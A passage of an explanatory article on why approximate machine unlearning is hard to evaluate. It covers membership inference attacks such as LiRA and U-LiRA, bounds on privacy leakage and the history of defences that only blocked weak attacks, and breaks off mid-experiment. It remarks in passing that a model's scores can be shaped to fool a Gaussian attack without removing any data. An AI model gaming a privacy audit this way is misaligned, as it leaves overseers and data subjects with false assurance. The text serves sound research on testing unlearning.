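# Why evaluating approximate machine unlearning is hard: weak attacks, residual memorisation and false assurance of privacy

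## What unlearning promises and how it is tested

Machine unlearning is the removal of particular training data's influence from a trained machine-learning model. The computer scientists Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and most early work on it responded to Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a "right to be forgotten", under which they can ask for the erasure of their data. A developer can always meet such a request by training a new model without the data. Approximate unlearning requires less computation because it adjusts the existing model to imitate one trained without the data, but usually there is no proof that the imitation is good. Researchers therefore have to test whether the adjustment worked, usually with an attack that tries to detect the supposedly removed data. If the attack fails, the method passes. Much of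 the dispute over approximate unlearning is about how strongly a failed attack supports the claim that the data's influence is gone.

### Why deleting the record is not enough

The models in question are mostly neural networks. Training one means adjusting its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, in small steps until its outputs fit the training examples. This leaves traces of the examples spread across the weights. If a company deletes a photograph or a medical file from its database, the weights do not change, and no one can simply subtract the file's traces from them. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* that deep networks memorise details of specific examples, and that the mathematics of training is too irregular for anyone to work out easily how each example affected the weights.

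People want such traces removed for various reasons. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) notes that language models can repeat personal information from their training text, including social security numbers, or passages from copyrighted novels. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. A model trained on web text may answer questions about that person correctly, and the person may object. Sometimes the fact that a record was in the training data is itself private. If a hospital trained a diagnostic model on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can establish that a man's file was in the training data learns his diagnosis, even if the model never outputs any of the file. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Developers may also want to undo the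 effect of mislabelled or outdated examples, or to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

Retraining a model from scratch without the data to be removed ensures that the data cannot have influenced the new model, but it is very expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than 100 million dollars. Removal requests also arrive one after another, and the GDPR allows 30 days to deal with each. Lee and colleagues give the example of Bob asking for removal 31 days after Alice, which means the developer cannot wait and handle both requests in one retraining run.

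### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set contains the training examples to be removed, and the retain set contains the rest. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, and the usual definitions of successful unlearning refer to it.

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so running the same procedure twice on the same data gives two different models. The retrained model is therefore one draw from a distribution of possible models, and so is the unlearned model. Unlearning is exact when the two distributions are the same. One way to achieve this is to split the training data into shards, train a model on each, combine their predictions, and retrain only the model whose shard held the deleted example. Approximate unlearning, which some papers call inexact, only requires the two distributions to be close.

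Researchers often state "close" in a form that they borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what the output of a computation can reveal about any one person's data. In the version that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues give in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), an unlearning procedure meets the standard for two chosen numbers ε and δ if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

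$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model} \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained model} \in S] + \delta$$

and the inequality also holds with the two models swapped. With both numbers at zero, the distributions coincide. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, no kind of outcome can be more than about 11 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other. A few methods come with a proof that some such bound holds. For the rest, somebody has to estimate the gap by experiment.

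Hayes and colleagues explain why comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model weight by weight is not a valid test of unlearning. Two models trained on identical data can end up with different weights because of their starting values or the order of the examples. The neurons within a layer also have no fixed order, so swapping two of them, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the weight-by-weight comparison but not the function the network computes. Similar weights do not prove that the forget set's influence has gone either. Kurmanji and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Thudi and colleagues that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights.

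Goel and colleagues objected to the retraining standard in 2022 because changing a setting such as the learning rate changes the distribution of models that retraining produces, so a method can score worse for failing to match one particular training recipe. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own reference model and adds that the retain set may contain information correlated with the forget set. The objection is strongest against studies that retrain a single model and treat it as the truth. The formal definition partly answers it by fixing the training procedure in advance and comparing whole distributions, but this requires many training runs.

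Matching a retrained model does not mean failing on the forget set. A network that never trained on a certain photograph of a cat will usually still label it "cat", because it trained on other cats. What ought to disappear is only the extra that came from training on that photograph. Feldman's memorisation score, from 2020, measures this extra for an example $x$:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \Pr[\text{correct on } x \text{ after training with } x] - \Pr[\text{correct on } x \text{ after training without } x]$$

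The score is near zero for the ordinary cat. Triantafillou and colleagues describe the opposite case, a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A network can fit this example if it is in the training set but would not predict "chair" otherwise, so the score is high. Tests of unlearning have to find residual memorisation, which is information about the forget set that is still in the unlearned model but would not be in a retrained one.

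### How the common methods work

Most of the methods briefly train the model further with a different objective. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set, in the hope of reversing what training did. The procedure has no natural stopping point, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon diverges and produces gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

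Fine-tuning on the retain set continues ordinary training without the forget set, so that new updates may overwrite what the model learned from it. Some variants update only the layers nearest the output, and others combine this training with gradient ascent on the forget set.

SCRUB, a method from Kurmanji and colleagues, starts with two copies of the original model, a frozen "teacher" and a "student" that keeps training. The training alternates between pushing the student's outputs away from the teacher's on the forget set and pulling them closer on the retain set. This can leave the student with a conspicuously high error on the forgotten examples. A variant designed for privacy therefore measures the student's error at the end of training on comparable data from outside the training set, then goes back to the saved version of the student whose error on the forgotten examples is closest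 to that value.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues devised for language models, is a gentler form of gradient ascent. It also lowers the probability of the forget-set text, but its updates shrink towards zero as that probability falls further below its value under the original model.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its output. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) train the model so that, at one chosen layer, hazardous text produces activations close to a fixed random vector, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before. The later layers then receive little usable information about the hazardous text.

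### Guessing what was in the training data

None of these five methods carries a guarantee. Researchers most often test the results with a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given example was in its training data. The simplest kind uses the loss, since models tend to have a lower loss on examples from their training set. If a model has a loss of around 0.9 on chest scans it never trained on, but a loss of 0.1 on one patient's scan, an attacker would guess that this scan was in the training set.

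After good unlearning, the loss on the scan would be near 0.9, and the attacker could not use it to tell that the model had been trained on the scan. If the loss rose only to 0.4, the attacker could still tell. A rise to 6 would also reveal the training, because a model never trained on the scan would not do so badly on it. Lee and colleagues call these two failures under-unlearning and over-unlearning. Unchecked gradient ascent, which raises the error as far as it can, is therefore bad for privacy. Scans also differ in how hard they are to classify, so stronger attacks use a separate decision rule for each example.

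Hayes and colleagues set up the test as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns the forget set and tosses a coin to decide whether the attacker receives an example from the forget set or one that was never in the training data. The attacker has to say which it is. (In the classic attack, the members are instead examples that the model trained on and nobody has tried to remove.) If the unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, no attacker can do better than guessing.

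The true-positive rate is the share of members, in this case forgotten examples, that the attack correctly flags as members. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers when there are equally many of both:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{true-positive rate} + 1 - \text{false-positive rate}\right)$$

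so that 50 per cent is no better than tossing a coin. Imagine an attacker who faces 100 forgotten and 100 never-seen examples and flags 60 of the former and 40 of the latter. The balanced accuracy is 60 per cent. A second attacker flags only 21 examples, 20 of them forgotten ones. This attacker's balanced accuracy is 59.5 per cent, practically the same, yet nearly every accusation is right, and for those 20 people the unlearning has failed. This is why Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. They also keep two questions apart: whether an outsider with access only to the unlearned model can spot a forgotten example, and whether the developer can tell the unlearned model's outputs from a retrained model's. Similar overall accuracy settles neither, since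 two models can score alike and still treat individual forgotten examples differently.

For language models, researchers have built shared benchmarks:

- TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. The model trains on all of them and then has to forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent, and a statistical test compares it with a model that trained only on the remainder. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the de facto testbed for language models.
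- MUSE, by Lee and colleagues, applies six criteria, among them verbatim recall, privacy leakage and performance under repeated requests, to BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Of the eight methods that they tried, only one avoided severe privacy leakage.
- WMDP, by Li and colleagues, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU took the language model Zephyr-7B from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent on the biology questions, where blind guessing gives 25, and cost it one percentage point on a general knowledge test.

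TOFU compares its results with a retrained model, and so does MUSE when it measures privacy leakage. WMDP has no such reference and counts a lower score as better. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) object to reading such scores as evidence of deletion. A model that refuses every question will score close to zero, whereas a retrained model might well get some answers partly right.

### Removing examples and removing abilities

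A WMDP score shows whether a model has lost an ability. Removing an ability is a different goal from matching a model that never trained on certain documents, and Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate names for the two. Untraining removes the influence of the specific examples in the forget set, and its reference point is a model trained on everything else. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, treats the forget set as a sample of some concept or behaviour and aims to remove that concept or behaviour entirely. Its reference point is a model trained without any examples of it, including those left out of the forget set.

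They illustrate this with a dataset of shapes. The forget set holds two circles and a star, and the retain set has several other circles but few other stars. A perfectly untrained model still classifies the two circles correctly, because it can generalise from the remaining circles, but it misclassifies the star. A model that has unlearned "being a circle or a star" misclassifies every circle and star, whether or not it is in the forget set.

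Erasing personal data on request is an untraining problem. Removing knowledge of bioweapons is an unlearning problem, as is repairing a poisoned model when the developer has found only some of the poisoned examples. A method that does well at one problem may do badly at the other. In experiments that Triantafillou and colleagues cite, methods designed for untraining failed catastrophically when the forget set lacked some of the corrupted data.

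Membership inference is therefore a suitable test of untraining, but not of whether a dangerous ability has been removed. An attacker might be unable to tell that any document in the forget set was in the training data, while the model can still answer questions on the subject because of other documents. A correct answer about something in the forget set is evidence against a claim to have removed the concept, but not against a claim of untraining if a retrained model would give the same answer.

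Yoon and colleagues make a similar distinction but assign the names the other way round. They would keep "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set, and would call the other goals suppression, editing or alignment, because those goals depend on a policy choice, such as whether a model that must not help with bomb-making may still explain the relevant chemistry. Papers currently use "unlearning" for both, so a reader has to check which reference model, if any, a claim of successful unlearning is based on.

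## Why a failed attack proves little

When an attack on an unlearned model does no better than guessing, the developer has learned something about the attack. How much the result shows about the model depends on an argument in four steps:

1. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the distribution of unlearned models is close to the distribution of retrained models.
2. An attack that tells unlearned models from retrained ones shows that the two distributions are at least a certain distance apart.
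3. For neural networks of practical size, nobody knows of a feasible attack that is the best possible.
4. A failed attack therefore sets no upper limit on the distance.

Hayes and colleagues apply this argument to most of the earlier literature on approximate unlearning, which they think relied on attacks far from the best possible. For the same reason, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) score each method by the strongest of many attacks in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, their analysis of a 2023 competition that drew nearly 1,200 teams. Each step of this argument is open to a serious objection, though.

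### Whether undetectable differences matter

The formal definition of closeness covers every set of possible models, including sets that no real attacker could recognise. Two distributions might differ only in a pattern among the last digits of the weights that no computer could find in a lifetime. Failing an unlearning method for such a difference seems harsh. Cryptographers usually apply a weaker standard, calling a scheme secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

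Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, bring this standard to unlearning. They measure an attacker's advantage, which is how much more often the attacker answers "forgotten" for forgotten examples than for never-seen ones. The quality of an unlearning method is then

$$Q = 1 - \max_{\text{efficient attackers}} \text{advantage}$$

This is arguably a better standard for privacy than the original one, but it does not make a failed attack more informative. The maximum still covers every efficient attacker, including unknown ones, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that no one can compute it exactly. They approximate it with several published attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a retrained model scored 0.993, close to the ideal of 1. The original model, from which nothing had been removed, scored 0.587. Tu and colleagues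 attribute the original model's score partly to the weakness of current attacks. Some of the score may be genuine, since models hardly memorise many ordinary examples, but how much cannot be determined from the score alone.

### What a successful attack establishes

Take a single example $x$. Let $P$ be the distribution of models that trained on $x$ and then unlearned it, and $Q$ the distribution of models that never trained on it. An attack on $x$ amounts to a set $S$ of models for which the attacker answers "this model trained on $x$". Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability $P(S)$, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is $Q(S)$. The total variation distance between the distributions is the largest gap that any set can produce, so

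$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \;\le\; \max_{S}\,|P(S) - Q(S)| \;=\; \text{total variation distance}$$

The left-hand side is the advantage. Balanced accuracy is one half plus half the advantage, so an attack with 59.5 per cent balanced accuracy has an advantage of 0.19 and proves that the distance is at least 0.19.

The same reasoning gives a bound on ε. If unlearning is (ε, δ)-close to retraining, the definition applies to the attacker's set $S$ as it does to any other:

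$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

If the inequality holds for every example, it also holds for rates averaged over many examples, which is how researchers usually estimate them.

In the earlier example, a selective attack flagged 20 of 100 forgotten examples and one of 100 never-seen ones. A broad attack that flags 59.5 and 40.5 per cent has the same balanced accuracy but implies a much smaller ε:

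| Attack | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | ε is at least (δ = 0) | ε is at least (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 20% | 1% | 59.5% | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Broad | 59.5% | 40.5% | 59.5% | 0.38 | 0.20 |

An ε of 3.0 means that some outcome is 20 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining. The selective attack found such an outcome, while the broad attack found only outcomes about one and a half times as likely. The δ term allows for differences that the bound on ratios does not cover. At δ = 0.19 both attacks imply an ε of zero, because δ is then as large as their whole advantage.

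The definition also holds with the two distributions swapped, which gives a similar bound based on the attacker's "never trained on it" answers. Triantafillou and colleagues use whichever bound is larger. In their main experiments on the competition's task, which uses a model that predicts age from photographs of faces, they draw 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models. For each forgotten photograph, they record every model's confidence, try many decision rules and keep the one that gives the largest ε.

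An attack can also succeed for the wrong reason, for instance because the forgotten and never-seen examples come from different sources. Its error rates then do not measure the distance between $P$ and $Q$, and the bound does not apply.

### Chance and the number of trials

The formulas assume that the true error rates are known, but experimenters only have estimates. The selective attack's rates came from only 20 correct accusations and one false one, each out of 100 examples. At the unfavourable end of an exact 95 per cent confidence interval for each rate, the TPR is 12.7 per cent and the FPR is 5.4 per cent, which lowers the bound on ε from 3.0 to about 0.8. With 10,000 independent examples of each kind and the same observed rates, the bound would be about 2.8.

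A small test can miss even a very large leak. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) reports that one test gave a lower bound of zero on the leak after ten runs, even when the attack made no mistakes. In another experiment, with 200,000 test points, the bound could not rise above about 10.19. This is because an attack that makes no false accusations in 100,000 trials might still have a true false-accusation rate of about 4 in 100,000, and the confidence interval has to allow for that.

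An attack can also look better than it is if an experimenter tries hundreds of thresholds and reports the best one on the same data, because some of that threshold's success may be luck. Triantafillou and colleagues checked for this effect and found that it did not change how the competition's methods ranked.

More trials reduce the uncertainty about the attack being run. A million trials of the broad attack would establish very precisely that it supports a bound of 0.38, but they would not reveal that a selective attack on the same models supports a bound of 3.0. The confidence interval accounts for random variation in the models and examples drawn, but not for a poor choice of attack.

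### Why the best attack is out of reach

In theory, the best attack is a likelihood-ratio test, which by the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 has the highest possible true-positive rate for any given false-positive rate. The attacker calculates how probable the model would be if it had unlearned the example and how probable it would be if it had never trained on it, divides the first probability by the second, and flags the example if the ratio is high enough. Hayes and colleagues built their attack, U-LiRA, on this test. If U-LiRA fails, it may therefore seem that no other attack could succeed.

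However, the exact ratio requires the probability of a complete set of weights, often millions of numbers, under each distribution, and no one can compute that. U-LiRA makes three substitutions:

- In place of the full distributions it uses a limited number of shadow models, which the attacker trains to see how outputs differ with and without the example. In the main image experiments there were 128 of each kind per example.
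- In place of the weights it uses one number, the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct label, rescaled as $\ln(p/(1-p))$.
- It assumes that this number follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, among models of each kind.

Any of these substitutions can lose the information that would have given the example away. With the Gaussian assumption, this can happen when models that never trained on an example give it scores clustered around 5, while unlearned models give it scores near 3 or 7 but seldom in between. The two groups can have the same average and spread. Because those two values fully describe a Gaussian, the attacker fits two nearly identical bell curves and can hardly tell the groups apart. Hayes and colleagues built a toy example of this kind, in which U-LiRA was right about 58 per cent of the time. They then replaced the Gaussians with a kernel density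 estimate, which places a small bump at each observed score and adds the bumps up, so it can follow a curve with two peaks. Accuracy rose to nearly 80 per cent on the same models and scores.

They found a milder case among their real results, where the scores for one CIFAR-10 photograph were lopsided, with a long tail. The Gaussian version of the attack reached 50.1 per cent accuracy, which looks like nearly perfect unlearning, but the kernel density version reached 55.6 per cent. They picked this photograph to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often the problem arises.

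Always using a kernel density estimate instead of a Gaussian would not solve this problem. A Gaussian has only two parameters, which an attacker can estimate fairly well from 128 models, while a kernel density estimate must recover the distribution's whole shape from the same data and may do so badly. Which version works better depends on the unlearning method. Triantafillou and colleagues found that the methods they tested produced score distributions of various shapes. No single cut-off could separate some of these from the distributions of retrained models, so they added attacks with two cut-offs. Hayes and colleagues note that anyone can easily give a model two-peaked scores without retraining it. Someone could do this deliberately to weaken the Gaussian attack without removing any data's influence.

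U-LiRA detected leaks that earlier attacks on unlearning had missed. Within about a year, Naderloui and colleagues reported that U-LiRA had itself substantially underestimated leakage, partly because its tests used randomly chosen examples.

Another approach is to verify closeness directly by sampling, without relying on particular attacks. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, studied the equivalent problem for differential privacy: whether someone who can only query an algorithm can confirm that it is as private as its owner claims. They proved that if a tester can verify a guarantee efficiently, there are two databases that an attacker can efficiently tell apart. For the levels of privacy that researchers usually consider reasonable, verification required an infeasible number of queries. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential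 Privacy* (2022) adds that an ε measured on one pair of databases is only a lower bound on the overall ε. These theorems do not carry over exactly to approximate unlearning, but its definition has the same form as that of differential privacy. Similarly, a test on one forget set is far from enough to show that a method works for every forget set.

### Defences that passed their first tests

Failed attacks had already misled machine-learning researchers about defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier mislabels them. The standard attacks find the alteration by following the gradient, which shows how to change the pixels to raise the model's loss. By 2018 a number of defences appeared to withstand these attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined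 nine defences that one leading conference had accepted that year, none of which had been proven robust. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, using only the powers that the defences' designers had allowed an attacker.

For example, some of the defences cleaned each image in a step that had no usable gradient. The cleaned image was almost the same as the original, so Athalye and colleagues ran the model normally but computed the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. This approximation was accurate enough to find alterations that fooled the model. Such alterations had existed all along, but the defences had stopped the older attacks from finding them.

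Adversarial training, which trains the model on altered images, fared better. The attacks sometimes succeeded against it, but not often enough to contradict its designers' claims. So a defence that had survived earlier attacks did not always have a hidden weakness. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

They also listed five warning signs that a defence is merely blocking the gradient. One is that random guessing finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none. Researchers then began to treat the list as a sufficient test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, so passing the checklist is not conclusive either.

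Defences against membership inference have a similar history. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five training methods meant to make a model reveal less about its training data. One of them, HAMP, replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones that preserve only the order of the predicted classes. A standard attack based on confidence identified 2.1 per cent of the training examples at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Aerni and colleagues ignored the scores and checked whether the model correctly classified 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image. This nearly tripled the share of training examples they could identify.

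The study concluded that earlier evaluations of the five privacy defences had underestimated leakage by a factor of about ten. Part of the difference came from better attacks, and part from testing the examples most at risk instead of averaging over the dataset. All the experiments used CIFAR-10, and none of the five defences is an unlearning method. The result shows that several misleading evaluations passed peer review in a field whose tests are nearly the same as those for unlearning. It does not show what share of privacy defences would fail a better test, because the five were chosen as case studies.

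### How much evidence a failure provides

An audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues shows how hard a low score is to interpret. In each run they randomly choose half of a pool of candidate batches, train a model on data that includes them, unlearn them and have an attack guess which batches they were. When the pool is large, a small ε would make mostly correct guesses extremely unlikely, so a few runs can establish a very large lower bound on ε. On CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph collection with a hundred classes, they obtained bounds of about 80 for gradient ascent and for fine-tuning on the retain set, with randomly chosen forget data. On a model trained on Shakespeare's plays, the bound for gradient ascent was 0.17, which could mean either that gradient ascent works much better on that model or that the attack does not suit it.

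Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited a method with a proved limit on ε. Even when they loosened the limit to 100,000, which permits almost any leak, the measured lower bound stayed at about zero. They ask how much of this gap comes from a weak audit and how much from unlearning that is better than its guarantee. To find out, they studied much simpler models, for which the mathematics is tractable, and found a far smaller gap. In one case, the guaranteed ε was 10 and the measured lower bound was about 2.5. The question remains open for neural networks.

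These examples support the fourth step as a statement about bounds, but failed attacks are still useful evidence. As Aerni and colleagues point out, no one has proved that the encryption standard AES or the hash function SHA-3 is secure. Engineers rely on both largely because capable people have tried to break them and failed. Aerni and colleagues also relied on failed attacks in their own comparison, where they judged the best-performing defence by how poorly their attacks did against it. That defence was a form of differentially private training with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless, with an ε above 100 million in one version.

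The more likely an attack is to succeed against a leaky method, the more its failure should reassure a developer. Suppose that half of all proposed methods leak and that the attack fails against 95 per cent of sound methods. If it detects only 20 per cent of leaky methods, a failed attack raises the probability that a method is sound from 50 to 54 per cent. If it detects 90 per cent of them, the probability rises to 90 per cent. The encryption standard AES has faced decades of public attempts to break it, whereas an unlearning method typically faces a handful of attacks, often chosen by its designers, and nobody has a good estimate of how many leaky methods those attacks would detect.

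Weak attacks may still be useful for comparing methods. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) observes that when one method scores better than another under U-LiRA, it generally also does so under a simpler attack.

Hayes and colleagues saw a similar order in their results. But the agreement is not reliable. Aerni and colleagues tested five defences, and one that trains the released model only on synthetic images looked the most private under the standard evaluation but was the second-leakiest under the stronger one. Even a correct ranking does not show how much the best method still leaks.

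## Average leakage and leakage from each example

Most early tests of approximate unlearning used a population attack, which applies the same decision rule to every example. A simple rule of this kind is to answer "the model trained on this" whenever the loss is below 0.5. Hayes and colleagues describe several versions from the earlier literature:

- Some researchers used a design that Shokri and colleagues introduced in 2017. The attacker trains shadow models, records their outputs on examples that they did and did not train on, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart. The classifier then judges the unlearned model's outputs.
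- Kurmanji and colleagues did without shadow models. They trained a classifier on the unlearned model's own losses, using half of the forget set and an equal number of test examples, and scored it on the other halves.
- Others trained a classifier to separate retained examples from test examples by how uncertain the model's predictions were, then checked on which side the forgotten examples fell.

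These evaluations usually reported one figure for the whole forget set. Both the shared rule and the single figure can hide the fact that the model still leaks some people's data.

### How an average hides exposed people

Imagine that 1,000 people ask a company to remove their records from a model. After unlearning, an attacker can always tell for 10 of them whether the model trained on their record, but can only guess for the other 990. The attacker's average accuracy is

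$$\frac{10 \times 100\% + 990 \times 50\%}{1{,}000} = 50.5\%$$

An attack that is right 50.5 per cent of the time about each person gets the same score, but it is practically useless. In a test with 1,000 forgotten and 1,000 never-seen records, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about one percentage point, so an experimenter who saw 50.5 per cent would probably report that the unlearning had worked.

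The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is more informative, provided the false-positive limit is low enough. Suppose the attacker flags the 10 exposed people and then flags others at random until reaching the limit. At a limit of 1 per cent, the attacker flags about 20 of the 1,000 forgotten records, twice as many as by guessing. At 0.1 per cent, the attacker flags about 11, eleven times as many as by guessing.

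Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* about ordinary models, which had not undergone unlearning. They tested the simplest population attack, a single threshold on the loss, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attack's balanced accuracy of 60 per cent suggested a real threat to privacy, but it could not confidently identify any image that the model had trained on. Among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses of membership should be most reliable, it was right only 48 per cent of the time. Among the 1 per cent with the highest loss, it was always right that the model had not trained on them.

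### Why one threshold does not suit every example

Some examples are harder than others, whether or not the model trained on them. Suppose an ordinary photograph of a car has a loss of 0.05 in models that never trained on it and 0.01 in models that did. For a strange photograph of a car, taken from underneath, the losses are 4 and 0.5. An attacker who flags every loss below a single threshold must set it above 0.5 to catch the strange photograph when it was in the training data, and will then also flag the ordinary one when it was not. With separate thresholds, say 0.03 for the ordinary photograph and 2 for the strange one, the attacker gets all four cases right.

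Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that images differ in two separate ways. Some have a high loss in models that did not train on them, and some keep a fairly high loss even in models that did.

A shared rule can also repeatedly misclassify the same example. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, a comparison of 18 unlearning methods, ran a population attack on ten models trained from scratch without the forget set. The attack wrongly labelled the same 10 per cent of the forget-set images as forgotten data in all ten models. If each label were a coin toss, this would happen to about one image in a thousand. Presumably these images have similar losses in every model, so a single threshold puts them on the same side each time.

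### From the likelihood ratio to a practical attack

A per-example attack uses a separate decision rule for each example. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) is the best known. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely regard it as the leading attack at very low false-positive rates among those that need only a model's outputs.

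Like U-LiRA, which derives from it, LiRA approximates the likelihood-ratio test. For an example $x$, the test compares how probable the model is under two hypotheses:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\text{model} \mid x \text{ was in the training data})}{p(\text{model} \mid x \text{ was not in the training data})}$$

In place of the model, LiRA uses the rescaled confidence $\varphi = \ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in the correct label for $x$. Raw confidences crowd against 0 and 1, where a bell curve fits badly. After rescaling, confidences of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9, which spreads out values that were nearly the same. Carlini and colleagues found that the rescaled values roughly follow a bell curve, while neither the raw confidences nor the losses do. The attacker can then summarise each hypothesis by an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, estimated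 from shadow models, and the ratio becomes

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\varphi;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\varphi;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at $\varphi$. If the two curves have the same standard deviation, the formula simplifies to

$$\ln \Lambda = \frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma^2}\left(\varphi - \frac{\mu_{\text{in}}+\mu_{\text{out}}}{2}\right)$$

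The ratio is above 1 when $\varphi$ lies on the "in" side of the midpoint between the two averages. Each example has its own averages and therefore its own threshold. The evidence is stronger when the averages are far apart compared with the spread.

On CIFAR-10, LiRA identified 8.4 per cent of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, while the single loss threshold identified none. Their balanced accuracies were much closer, at 63.8 and 59.4 per cent.

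### U-LiRA step by step

Ordinary LiRA compares models that trained on an example with models that did not. After unlearning, this is the wrong comparison, because the unlearned model has trained on the example and then changed. Hayes and colleagues followed earlier adaptations by Kurmanji and colleagues and by Pawelczyk and colleagues, and put unlearned models in place of the "in" models. To test whether a model still gives away one photograph, the attacker proceeds as follows:

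1. Draw a random training set that includes the photograph, train a shadow model on it, and run the unlearning method with the photograph in the forget set.
2. Train another shadow model without the photograph.
3. Record each model's confidence in the correct label for the photograph, and rescale it.
4. Repeat with new training sets until there are enough values of each kind.
5. Fit one bell curve to the values from the unlearned models and another to the values from the models that never saw the photograph.
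6. Find the rescaled confidence of the model under test and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

If the heights are $h_u$ for the unlearned models and $h_n$ for the never-trained ones, the estimated probability that the model trained on the photograph is

$$p_{\text{member}} = \frac{h_u}{h_u + h_n}$$

The attacker answers "trained and then unlearned" if this probability is above one half. Suppose the unlearned models' values average 4 and the never-trained models' values average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model under test with a value of 3 gives curve heights of about 0.24 and 0.05, so the probability is 82 per cent. If the unlearned models averaged −2, the photograph would be just as exposed, because the curves would be equally far apart.

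One shadow model can be used for many examples. If each model trains on a random half of the data, every photograph is in the training set of about half the models.

### The experiment on photographs

Hayes and colleagues released their study in 2024 and published it at a conference on secure machine learning in 2025. They trained 256 ResNet-18 models, a standard design for image recognition, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. For each unlearning method, they unlearned 40 different forget sets separately from every model, producing 10,240 unlearned models. Each forget set contained 200 randomly chosen photographs from the dog class. Of the set-ups Kurmanji and colleagues had used earlier, this was the hardest for membership inference.

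The study covered seven methods. Four were gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set, a combination of the two, and SCRUB. Two others change only the last block of the network. The seventh, the sparsity method, fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Hayes and colleagues searched for good settings for each method and discarded runs that failed that method's criteria for success.

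They then used half of the unlearned models as shadow models and attacked the other half. For each of the 5,000 dog photographs, U-LiRA used 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it. For each of the 5,120 attacked models, the attacker had to tell the 200 unlearned photographs from 200 dog photographs that the model had never trained on.

For comparison, they tried several population attacks and kept the one that worked best, a classifier like the one Kurmanji and colleagues had used. It had an advantage over U-LiRA because it could learn from labelled outputs of the model under attack, while U-LiRA had to learn from other models.

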